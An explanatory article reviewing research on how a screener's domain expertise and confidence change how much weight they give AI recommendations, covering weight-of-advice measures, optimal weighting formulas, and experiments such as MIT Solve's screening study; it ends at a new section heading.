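# How a screener's expertise changes the influence of AI recommendations

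## Screening, advice and expertise: what is measured

A business student and an experienced reviewer of health ventures read the same grant application, and each sees the same AI recommendation to reject it. The student rejects the application and the reviewer sends it forward. These decisions alone don't show whether the AI influenced either of them. The student may have deferred to the AI while the reviewer resisted it, or the student may have disliked the application from the first paragraph and the AI changed nothing.

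A screener makes the first-round decision on whether an applicant, proposal or case goes forward. Research on AI-assisted screening asks whether screeners who know less about the field move further towards the AI's recommendation, and whether doing so makes their decisions better or worse. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual answer from earlier work, that experts discount good recommendations while novices follow bad ones. This claim is hard to test because researchers measure both expertise and advice-following in several ways, and the measures do not always agree.

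### The first-round screen

A first-round screen picks out the submissions that deserve a closer reading. MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for social ventures. It received over 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff normally remove about half before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff check five criteria in order and stop at the first failure: whether the application is complete and intelligible, whether a prototype exists, whether the idea addresses the question, whether it uses technology, and whether it is good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. A wrong rejection (a false negative) is harder to correct than a wrong pass (a false positive), because outside judges never see a rejected application, while a wrong pass takes up some of a judge's time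 but can still be caught in a later round.

Screeners use AI because large numbers of applications take so long to review. According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, the 2025 round brought more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours to review by hand, or about four minutes each. MIT Solve reports that an AI tool halved the time and kept the quality of evaluation, though this is its account of its own tool. Venture capital firms have the same problem, looking at about 101 opportunities for each deal they close, according to a figure that Lane and colleagues cite.

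In hiring, "reject" can stand for quite different judgments. Zhao and Wei point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) that "matching" covers finding candidates, checking them against stated requirements, predicting whether they will respond, and recommending an interview. These tasks have different inputs, and errors in them have different consequences.

The correct screening decision is often unknown. No one can observe how a rejected venture would have done with funding, and the quality of a new idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. Past records are of limited help. Zhao and Wei warn that clicks and applications reflect a mixture of who saw a job, who wanted it and who could do it, and that agreement with human recruiters does not establish that a system is right. Experimenters can use a task with a known answer, which makes errors easy to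 count but may resemble screening only loosely. Or they can keep the real task and use a substitute for the correct answer, such as ratings by outside judges, who can also be wrong.

### The advice experiment

Psychologists used the judge-advisor system to study advice long before anyone applied it to AI. A participant makes a first judgment, receives advice, and then makes a final judgment. The difference between the two judgments measures the advice's influence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the move from human to AI advisors and dates the surge of such studies to around 2020.

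Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) used this design to study human advice in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*. They asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group wrote down an estimate, saw five estimates by other people, and then answered again. They kept their first number in 52.5 per cent of cases. A second group saw six estimates by others without learning which food was in question, so they could not form a view of their own. Their final answers were off by an average of 66 calories, compared with 76 in the first group.

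In many real screens, the screener sees the application and the recommendation together, without first recording a judgment. Studying screening this way is closer to practice, but it leaves the researcher with no first judgment to compare with the final one. The screener may still form one privately. When Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel repeated their experiment without asking for a first estimate, people who knew the name of the food still did worse than those who did not, by about the same margin. The people who knew the name had apparently formed a private estimate anyway and favoured the advice close to it.

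The influence of AI output also depends on when people see it. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, people agreed more with a summary when they saw it before the reviews, and a summary shown afterwards often had no effect on their opinions. Experiments that ask for a judgment before showing the AI's advice may therefore understate how much the same people would defer if they saw the advice first. Of 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this sequential design and only 4 showed the advice alongside the task (some did both).

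### Weight of advice and follow rates

For numerical judgments, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a screener first gives an application 80 points out of 100, the AI gives it 40, and the screener settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 80) / (40 − 80) = 0.25, which means the screener moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's score. A value of 0 means the screener ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means the screener adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. If the screener moves away from the advice, to 85, the weight is negative, and researchers commonly record it as zero, which raises the average a little.

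A mean of 0.25 could come from a hundred screeners who each moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from 25 who adopted it outright and 75 who ignored it. The many unchanged answers in the calorie experiment suggest that its average at least partly reflects the second pattern. The formula also leaves out the correct answer, so it can't show whether moving a quarter of the way was too little because the AI was right, or too much because it was badly wrong.

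For pass-or-reject decisions, researchers can use two follow rates: the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation when it is right, and the share that match when it is wrong. The first rate minus the second measures discrimination, which here means how well screeners tell good recommendations from bad ones. The table uses invented numbers for 100 applications, with the AI right on 80 of them.

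| | Student | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the AI when it is right (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
| Matches the AI when it is wrong (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 6 (30%) |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 45 points |
| Matches the AI overall | 88 | 66 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 74 |

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, as the student does 16 times out of 20. Under-reliance means rejecting its recommendation when it is right, which the reviewer does 20 times out of 80. The reviewer is far better at spotting bad recommendations but still makes two fewer correct decisions, because she also rejects good ones. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two kinds of error. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that the same gain in accuracy can come from accepting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart.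 In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices, and showing them that two parts of the AI system agreed made them follow its advice more, whether or not the advice was right.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, out of complacency or a belief that the machine knows better, so a screener follows wrong recommendations that she could have caught. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, which leads a screener to reject correct recommendations. Raees and Papangelis link this aversion to a belief that the system is inferior. A follow rate alone cannot establish either tendency, since a student who follows a wrong recommendation may have checked it carefully but lacked the knowledge to see the fault.

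### Agreement without influence

A screener can agree with the AI without *deference*, which means moving one's decision towards the recommendation. Two people judging independently will also agree on many applications. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) notes that when a person and an advisor judge independently, their rate of agreement follows from their accuracies. For yes-or-no decisions, if the screener is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is the probability that both are right or both are wrong.

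If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer who is also right 80 per cent of the time would agree with it on 68 per cent of applications without seeing its recommendations. A student who is right 60 per cent of the time would agree on 56 per cent. Raw agreement would therefore make the expert look more deferential than the student, even though the AI influenced neither of them. Real screeners and AI systems also tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so how often they agree without advice has to be measured and cannot be calculated from their accuracy alone.

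One remedy is to look only at cases where the first judgment and the AI disagreed. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only in those cases, after a trial with ten students in which nobody changed a decision that the advice confirmed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements into four outcomes. A person who was right at first can reject or follow wrong advice, and a person who was wrong can follow or reject correct advice. This scheme defines over-reliance more narrowly than the table above, because it leaves out people who would have made the same mistake without advice.

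If a study doesn't record people's judgments before they see the AI's recommendation, it needs a control condition in which people decide without seeing it. In the MIT Solve experiment, each screener worked under two of three conditions, one of which hid the recommendation. Some of the unaided decisions therefore came from people who had already worked with the AI and may have picked up its standards. Screeners' decisions matched the AI's in 54 per cent of cases when they could not see its recommendation, 73 per cent when they saw only its verdict, and 75 per cent when they also saw written reasons. Seeing the recommendation thus raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it. The increase was larger when the AI recommended rejecting an application. In those cases, 38 per cent of unaided decisions agreed with the AI, and seeing the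 verdict alone added about 22 points. When the AI recommended passing an application, 78 per cent of unaided decisions agreed, and the recommendation added 10 points.

Even the 10 and the 22 are not directly comparable, because screeners who already agreed with the AI had no room to move. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) accounts for this by calculating, for each case, what fraction of the control group's disagreement with the AI disappeared in the group with advice. A rough version for MIT Solve, using the overall percentages, gives 10 of 22 points (45 per cent) for "pass" and 22 of 62 (35 per cent) for a bare "reject", so "pass" has the larger effect by this measure, although "reject" has the larger raw change. The raw change is more useful to an organisation worried about how many applications the AI turns away, and the fraction to a psychologist studying willingness to defer.

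### Who counts as an expert

Domain expertise is knowledge of the field being judged, but no study observes it directly. Some studies use credentials as a proxy. *Painting the black box white* (2022), for example, compared 25 residents with 19 specialists in cardiology, who read heart tracings before and after seeing a simulated AI's diagnosis. Other studies count years of work, which measure exposure but are a poor guide to what a person learned from it. A test of skill on the same task without AI comes closest to measuring the ability a screener needs to catch an error, but it requires a known answer, which screening often lacks.

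Lane and colleagues defined expertise by affiliation with MIT Solve. Their 72 experts were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and other affiliates, and their 156 non-experts were students and recent graduates. Affiliation probably tracks familiarity with MIT Solve's standards better than it tracks knowledge of global health, the subject of the applications.

In a study of personal-finance decisions, Wolczynski and colleagues classed people by how expert they rated themselves, and they state that their "experts" need no professional qualification. A confident amateur therefore counts as an expert in their study but as a novice in one that checks credentials. If the two studies disagree about whether experts resist AI, both may be right, because they measure expertise differently.

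Skill with AI is different from knowledge of the field. Lane and colleagues use the term "AI interaction expertise" for the ability to interpret, question and use what an AI system produces. They infer it from how screeners behaved, so the evidence that it is a distinct skill is early. The distinction still makes sense, because a veteran grant reviewer may never have used a language model, while a student may use one every day.

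### Expertise as a moderator

The claim that novices defer more is a claim about moderation. A moderator is a factor that changes the size of another factor's effect, and here expertise would change the effect of the AI recommendation. Suppose that students reject 30 per cent of a set of applications unaided and 55 per cent when the AI advises rejection, while reviewers go from 50 per cent to 60. The reviewers end up agreeing with the AI more often, but the AI moved them by only 10 points and moved the students by 25. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 15 points. In a regression it is the coefficient *d*:

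share rejecting = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × expert + *d* × (AI × expert)

AI and expert each take the value 0 or 1. In the example, *a* is 30, *b* is 25 (the AI's effect on students), *c* is 20 (the gap between the groups without AI) and *d* is −15. Only *d* shows whether expertise changes the AI's influence.

An interaction can even reverse the direction of an effect. Wolczynski and colleagues found that when an AI sometimes withheld its advice, the advice it did give was more persuasive to people who felt expert and tended to be less persuasive to people who did not. Averaging over everyone would have hidden both responses.

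Researchers can assign the AI at random but almost never assign expertise that way, so a significant interaction between the two shows that experts and non-experts respond differently without showing that knowledge is the reason. At MIT Solve, 113 of the 156 non-experts were undergraduates earning course credit, while the experts were paid and many had a working tie to the organisation. The two groups therefore differed in age, motivation and stake in the outcome as well as in expertise.

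The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant interaction as proof that the groups are alike. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested a related question, whether the link between people's initial confidence and their use of the AI's answer differed between two kinds of support. The odds ratio for the interaction was 0.94, where 1 would mean no difference, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.59. The data are therefore compatible with a considerably stronger link under either kind of support.

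Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. With two groups of equal size, each group's effect is estimated from half the participants, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their noise. The standard error is twice that of the overall AI effect, so an experiment needs about four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and more for a smaller one. Few studies recruit both experts and non-experts. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices. Lane and colleagues did recruit both groups, found no significant interaction in their overall analysis, and concluded that the AI's influence was consistent across experts and non-experts, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports. To show that the groups are alike, researchers would have to specify in advance the smallest difference that matters and then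 obtain an interval narrow enough to exclude it.

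## Why people who know less give advice more weight

A screener who knows little about global health has good reason to rely on advice about a global-health venture, because her own score is likely to be less accurate than an expert's. Novices who move further towards an AI's recommendation than experts do may therefore be using it sensibly. To tell whether they move too far, one has to compare the weight they give the advice with the weight that would make their final scores most accurate, rather than with the weight experts give it.

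### The best weight on advice

Forecasters worked out how to find this best weight when they began combining predictions from different sources. If *w* is the weight of advice, then

final score = (1 − w) × own score + w × AI's score

Let s_h be the spread (standard deviation) of the human's errors and s_a the spread of the AI's. Let r be the correlation between the two, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. If neither the human nor the AI leans consistently too high or too low, the variance of the final score's error (the square of its spread) is

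(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

best w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the method to Bates and Granger, who proposed it for pairs of forecasts in 1969. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula with the last term written as a covariance. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) applies the version that assumes unrelated errors to the judge-advisor experiment. In that version, if the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, the advice should get 75 per cent of the weight.

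Suppose applications are scored out of 100, and errors have a spread of 10 points for both the AI and an expert, and 20 points for a novice.

| | Novice (spread 20) | Expert (spread 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the AI, unrelated errors | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Error at the best weight | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Error at a weight of 0.5 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Error at a weight of 0.3 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Best weight on the AI, r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
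| Error at that weight | 10.0 | 8.7 |

The novice should give the AI's score a weight of 0.8 and the expert should give it 0.5, so good judgment would produce a large difference between them. If both give it only 0.3, the expert loses half a point of accuracy and the novice loses more than five. The novice would do worse than if she had copied the AI's score, which is off by 10 points. To justify a weight of 0.3, she would have to believe her own errors had a spread of about 6.5 points, a third of their real size.

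A novice and an AI that read the same application may make the same mistakes, for instance because both rate polished prose too highly. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the novice's best weight on the AI's advice is 1.0, and her own opinion adds nothing. This happens once the correlation r reaches s_a / s_h, so less accurate screeners reach that point with less overlap. At the same correlation, the expert's best weight stays at 0.5 because she and the AI are equally accurate, but she gains less from the advice than before. Copying the AI outright would discard her useful knowledge and give her an error of 10 instead of 8.7.

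### Experiments with human advisers

Most of what psychologists know about how people weigh advice comes from experiments in which the adviser is another person. Participants usually give their own estimate more weight than the adviser's, a tendency called egocentric discounting. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured this tendency in three studies. According to *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), participants in those studies gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both. In one study, they saw the correct answer after each question and could compare their own accuracy with the adviser's, but they still favoured their own estimates.

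*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 independent datasets from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true figure may be lower, because there were signs that studies finding low weights had gone unpublished. People gave advisers a weight of 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality.

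Researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight, but it is right only when judge and adviser are equally accurate, so 0.48 is not necessarily close to ideal. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that many experiments supply expert advice, and that a judge who gives such advice equal weight is still discounting it. By the formula, an adviser whose errors are half as large as the judge's should get a weight of 0.8. A judge who gives that adviser 0.48 therefore falls further short of the right weight than one who gives a peer 0.37.

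People also gave advice more weight on uncertain or subjective questions, such as sales forecasts, than on questions with one correct answer (0.55 versus 0.35 when the adviser's description was neutral). Scoring a grant application is closer to the first kind, so screeners may move further toward the advice than experiments with dates and distances suggest. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of the judges' age, gender or national culture. They did not test how much the judges knew, so the evidence on knowledge has to come from individual experiments.

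In one of these, *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) created differences in expertise by giving people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task. They then withdrew feedback for a test session and offered advice from advisers with more or less experience. Everyone took more advice from advisers more experienced than themselves, and the amount grew with the gap in experience, much as it should under the formula. According to Yaniv, people in this experiment typically shifted 20 to 30 per cent of the way to the advice.

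Two other results fit the formula less well. First, even experienced judges took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer read this as a reluctance to reject help completely, although a less accurate adviser also deserves some weight if her errors are independent of the judge's. Second, experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, though the formula does not include importance. Harvey and Fischer suggest that these judges wanted to share responsibility for a possible mistake. An expert screener might defer for the same reason when a rejection could bring complaints.

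Yaniv (2004) tested the effect of knowledge directly. In the first study, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events from the past 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own answer beside another student's answer drawn at random from a pool, and gave a final estimate, earning a bonus for accuracy. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave it less than 0.5. When Yaniv split the group in half by the accuracy of their first answers, the more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half gave it 0.33.

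The less knowledgeable half still gave the advice too little weight. Before advice, the average error was 46.3 years in the high-knowledge half and 66.0 in the low-knowledge half, while the advisers' answers were off by 49.6. If we use these averages in place of the spreads and treat the errors as unrelated, the formula gives best weights of about 0.47 and 0.64. Both halves fell short by roughly 0.3, as if their own errors were little more than half their real size. This calculation is rough. Yaniv compared each answer with the truth and found a smaller shortfall, with an average best weight of 0.44 across all participants. Some people in the low-knowledge half may also have been unlucky rather than ignorant, because Yaniv sorted participants by the same answers they later revised.

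These students lost little accuracy by discounting advice. Advice cut the average error from 46.3 to 38.9 years in the high-knowledge half and from 66.0 to 50.7 years in the low-knowledge half. Yaniv calculated that raising every weight on advice by 0.17 would have improved the final answers by only another 3 to 6 per cent, a gain too small to be statistically significant. The advisers were other students, about as accurate as the people they advised, and when the adviser is a peer, most of the benefit comes from considering a second opinion at all. The novice in the scoring example loses much more by discounting advice because the AI is much better than she is.

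Two more studies varied how far the advice was from the participant's first answer. The second study had 48 participants and again used other people's real answers, which were on average 24, 50 or 94 years away. The third had 76 participants, and a computer generated the advice by shifting each person's own answer up or down by a similar number of years.

| Weight of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
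|---|---|---|---|
| Real advice, high knowledge | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real advice, low knowledge | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computer-made advice, high knowledge | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computer-made advice, low knowledge | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With real advice, the gap in weight between the groups was small and not statistically significant when the advice was near people's initial estimates, but it widened to 0.32 when the advice was far from them. Yaniv's post hoc explanation suggests that people who know the subject take a large disagreement as a sign that the adviser is wrong, while people who don't know it suspect themselves. If screeners behave the same way, a study will find little difference between novices and experts when the AI mostly agrees with them, and would have to look at sharp disagreements to find one. But the pattern is not firmly established. With computer-made advice,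 the weights fell at about the same rate in both groups, and a later study, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, concluded that the relation between distance and weight is more complex than earlier work assumed.

Novices benefited more from the real advice. Their average error fell from 63.5 to 46.7 years, while the more knowledgeable group's fell from 35.4 to 33.2. The computer-made advice helped neither group much. The computer moved each participant's answer towards the truth half the time and away from it the other half, so the advice contained all of the participant's own error plus some noise. By the formula, the best fixed weight on such advice was zero, but novices gave it between 0.30 and 0.38. They could not know that the "adviser" had no independent information, and a screener reading an AI's score often cannot tell whether the AI has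 any.

### Averages and all-or-nothing choices

People often treat advice as all or nothing. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick, summarised by Bednarik and Schultze, people chose either their own estimate or the adviser's outright in nearly half the cases and took the plain average in about a fifth. In Yaniv's first study, 58 per cent of the weights were 0.3 or less and 22 per cent were 0.7 or more. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) therefore model people as first deciding whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then choosing a weight only if they compromise.

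In the scoring example, a novice who moves 30 per cent of the way towards the AI's score on every application has an error of 14.3 points. A novice who copies the AI on a random 30 per cent of applications and ignores it on the rest gives it the same average weight but has an error of 17.6 points. For the expert, the errors are 7.6 and 10 points. If a study reports only that novices gave more weight to advice, they may have moved further towards it or copied it more often, and copying more often produces less accurate scores at the same average weight.

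### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's conclusion. They weight each opinion by the evidence they can find for it, so they favor their own. Novices can recall fewer reasons, so they give the advice relatively more weight, as the experiments found. This account also implies that advisers who give reasons should have more influence, particularly over people with few reasons of their own.

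Anchoring is another possible explanation. People may start from their own first estimate and adjust it too little, however good or bad it was. On the simplest version, novices and experts should move the same fraction of the way towards the advice, but Yaniv's participants did not. Anchoring may still explain part of the discounting. In the calorie experiment, people who could not form their own estimate made better use of other people's, though Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report that they were less confident in their answers. When screeners see the AI's score before settling on their own, they would anchor less on their own judgement, or anchoring would pull them towards the AI.

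People may also discount advice because they think they are more accurate than they are. If everyone underestimates their own errors by the same proportion, novices will still give advice more weight than experts, because they know that they know less. If novices overrate themselves most, they may give advice hardly more weight than experts and fall furthest below the weight that would make their estimates most accurate. The rough calculation from Yaniv's first study fits equal overconfidence, since the more and less knowledgeable halves both acted as if their errors were about half their real size. But people who know less also have fewer reasons to recall for their own opinions, so the same numbers fit Yaniv's account equally well.

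Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though the feedback on past accuracy was identical. People therefore know how to combine two estimates, but something about one of them being their own makes them less likely to do it. Harvey, Harries and Fischer (2000), in *Using advice and assessing its quality*, gave people advice from four sources and asked them how likely each piece was to be correct. Combining the advice according to these ratings produced better answers than people's own judgments. People assessed the advice better than they used it, so misjudging the adviser cannot be the whole explanation.

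Yaniv also considered motives, such as wanting to appear consistent or to think well of oneself. He found them less convincing because participants answered in private, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify themselves. Professional screeners often work under the opposite conditions. An experienced reviewer who has to defend her scores to colleagues may therefore have reasons to keep her own opinion that a student guessing the date of the Suez Canal does not, even if she has no resistance to algorithms.

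### Unknown errors and biased advice

To use the formula, a judge has to know how large her own errors and the adviser's are. Even forecasters, who can estimate both from past results, struggle to use the formula well. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes how the "optimal" weights perform poorly in practice and often lose to a plain average. One explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. Frazier and colleagues add that the usual tests have little power to detect a real improvement. In a simulation where the best weight was 0.25, at every sample size below 1,000, the tests failed more than half the time to show that it beat equal weighting.

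A screener rarely learns the right answer, so she has less evidence for deciding how much weight to give the AI. However, she only has to estimate the ratio between her accuracy and the AI's, and a rough estimate works fairly well. Bednarik and Schultze consider a judge who overrates her relative accuracy threefold, measured in error variances. In the scoring example, a novice who made this mistake would give the AI a weight of 0.57 and have an error of 10.3 points, compared with 8.9 at the best weight and 20 with no advice. An expert who made the same mistake would give the AI a weight of 0.25 and have an error of 7.9 points, compared with 7.1 at the best weight. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that weighting by perceived accuracy beats a plain average unless the difference in ability is small or hard to detect.

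The formula also treats a ten-point overestimate and a ten-point underestimate as equally bad. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights can change considerably when errors in one direction do more harm, as they do when a screener permanently rejects a good venture.

Bias is a bigger problem than imprecision for anyone who follows advice closely. Suppose the AI scores ventures by first-time founders 15 points too low on average, and nobody knows it. A novice who gives its score a weight of 0.8 will score these ventures 12 points too low on average as a result, and an expert who gives it 0.5 will score them 7.5 points too low. Counting both random error and bias, the novice's error is 15.0 points, which is still better than the 20 she would have managed alone. The expert's is 10.3, slightly worse than her unaided 10. If they knew the AI was this unreliable on such ventures but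 could not correct for it, the best weight would be about 0.55 for the novice and 0.24 for the expert. Averaging several screeners' scores does not remove the bias, because the AI shifts all of their scores in the same direction.

Discounting advice somewhat may be a reasonable habit to bring into an experiment. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis as *Context of advice*, argues that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but that trusting too readily can go very badly outside the experiment. When the adviser is honest and accurate, a novice loses much more by being cautious than an expert, who loses very little.

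## Confidence, self-rated expertise and reputation

Screeners who seldom learn how often they are wrong have to judge their accuracy by how confident they feel. Two screeners with the same error rate can therefore treat the same AI recommendation quite differently if one is more confident than the other.

### From confidence to deference

When the AI disagrees with a screener's pass-or-reject decision, she can only keep her answer or switch. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, models this choice as a threshold. If she cares only about accuracy, she should switch whenever the probability that her first answer is right, *p*, is lower than the probability that the AI's answer is right, *k*.

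The disagreement is itself evidence that she may be wrong. If she and the AI make their errors independently, the chance that her answer is the right one, given that the AI disagrees, is

*p*(1 − *k*) / [*p*(1 − *k*) + *k*(1 − *p*)]

A screener who is right 70 per cent of the time would be right in only 29 per cent of their disagreements with an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time. Few people who feel fairly sure of their own judgement would guess a number that low.

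The threshold rule works only if her confidence matches her accuracy. The table shows four invented screeners who disagree with the same AI.

| | Actually right | Thinks she is right | When the AI disagrees | Chance her first answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who knows her limits | 60% | 60% | Switches | 21% |
| Overconfident novice | 60% | 90% | Keeps her answer | 21% |
| Overconfident expert | 80% | 90% | Keeps her answer | 41% |
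| Expert who knows her accuracy | 90% | 90% | Keeps her answer | 61% |

Three of the four keep their answers, but only the last of those three should. The overconfident novice makes the worst mistake, because the recommendation she turns down has a 79 per cent chance of being right, compared with 59 per cent for the overconfident expert. Too little confidence also leads to mistakes. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time but puts her accuracy at 80 per cent would switch to the recommendation and give up the better answer.

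Real screeners are more confident about some applications than others, so a single accuracy figure is a simplification. The table still shows why low deference among experts is hard to interpret, since it could come from skill or from overestimating that skill.

### Professionals who discount advice

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared lay people with experienced professionals who make forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

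The professionals worked on national security for the US government, according to the summary in Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (2022). Lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, while the professionals heavily discounted both. "Algorithm aversion" is therefore a misleading name for the professionals' response, since they would apparently have discounted a colleague's advice too. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of someone else's, which fits this reading.

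The pattern also predates modern AI. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Allen and Choudhury cite, people who scored well on a baseball questionnaire used a helpful decision rule less than people who knew less about baseball, and made worse judgments as a result.

Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, studied the same question with chess players and an AI that explained its advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite their work as evidence that domain expertise lowers trust in such systems and makes people less likely to follow them. That doesn't by itself show that the stronger players were overconfident, since better players have good reason to take less advice. Their distrust is a mistake only if it makes their moves worse. The forecasting result is stronger evidence of overconfidence because it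 includes the loss of accuracy.

Chess also gives clearer feedback than geopolitical forecasting. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked, but a forecaster's judgments are much harder to link to outcomes. Allen and Choudhury suggest that years of forecasting experience may add little ability while still increasing resistance to advice. Screening looks more like forecasting in this respect. Allen and Choudhury also cite Li (2017), who studied grant evaluation at the US National Institutes of Health and found that evaluators whose own papers were close to a project's topic were better informed about its quality but also more biased about it. These evaluators have some grounds for confidence, though perhaps less than they think.

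### People who feel expert

Professionals differ from lay people in many ways besides confidence. The experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, on an AI that sometimes declines to advise, comes closer to isolating the feeling of expertise because it groups people by how they rate their own financial skill rather than by credentials.

The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks. Each person made eight decisions on topics such as retirement planning and credit cards. For each decision, they chose an option, rated their confidence, saw the AI's response and then chose again. Every scenario had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. When the AI gave advice, it always recommended one of the good options. Participants never learned whether their choices or the AI's recommendations were good.

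The AI advised 213 participants on every decision. The other 242 read that it would advise only when it judged its input to be beneficial, but it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random. On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation that differed from their first choice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
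|---|---|---|
| 115 people with the highest self-ratings | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The left-hand column is the most relevant to deference. When the AI always gave advice, people who felt expert accepted its recommendation about half as often as everyone else. Better first answers don't fully explain this difference. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first answer was good and how confident people were in it, the odds that a self-rated expert would switch were still only about a third of the odds for other people. A general belief in one's own competence seems to reduce deference even among people who are equally confident in their first answer.

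The high acceptance rate among the rest doesn't show good judgment either. When someone had already picked one of the two good options, the AI recommended the other, so switching meant deferring to the AI without improving the decision.

An AI that sometimes gave no recommendation raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 15 percentage points. Among the others it lowered acceptance by 5 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant and remained so when the researchers treated self-rated expertise as a continuous scale.

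The timing suggests that the AI's silences kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept its corrections. Wolczynski and colleagues examined decisions where these experts had started with a poor answer. With constant advice, the experts accepted the AI's correction 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. With the AI that sometimes withheld advice, they accepted it 61 per cent of the time early on and 67 per cent later. The AI's advice was sound throughout, so mistakes cannot explain the fall under constant advice. But the analysis rests on only 182 observations, and that fall was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.08).

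The researchers attribute the 15-point increase in acceptance to reduced fatigue. They reason that people who trust their own judgment have to resolve each disagreement with the AI, and that they face fewer disagreements when it makes fewer recommendations. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to make a recommendation (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), while the others reported 2.81 either way. However, this reduction in effort raised acceptance by an estimated 2.3 percentage points only. Either most of the increase has another cause, or the questionnaire, which people filled in at the end, measured effort poorly.

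When the researchers replaced the self-ratings with the accuracy of people's first answers, they found no significant difference in how more and less accurate people responded to the silences. The researchers conclude that belief in one's competence, rather than actual skill, is what matters. But a few financial decisions are a noisy test of competence and could easily miss a real difference. The experiment also doesn't show how a certified financial adviser or a veteran grant reviewer would react, since such people may have better reasons to feel expert.

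Self-reports of reliance on AI can also be inaccurate. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found that people said they had relied more on an AI when its recommendations were more explainable, but their decisions showed no such increase. Screeners who are asked how far they defer to the AI may therefore give a sincere but wrong answer. Hood also found that people who rated themselves non-experts accepted more recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time. Their deference depended partly on the format, which doesn't indicate whether the advice is right.

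### Knowledge of AI

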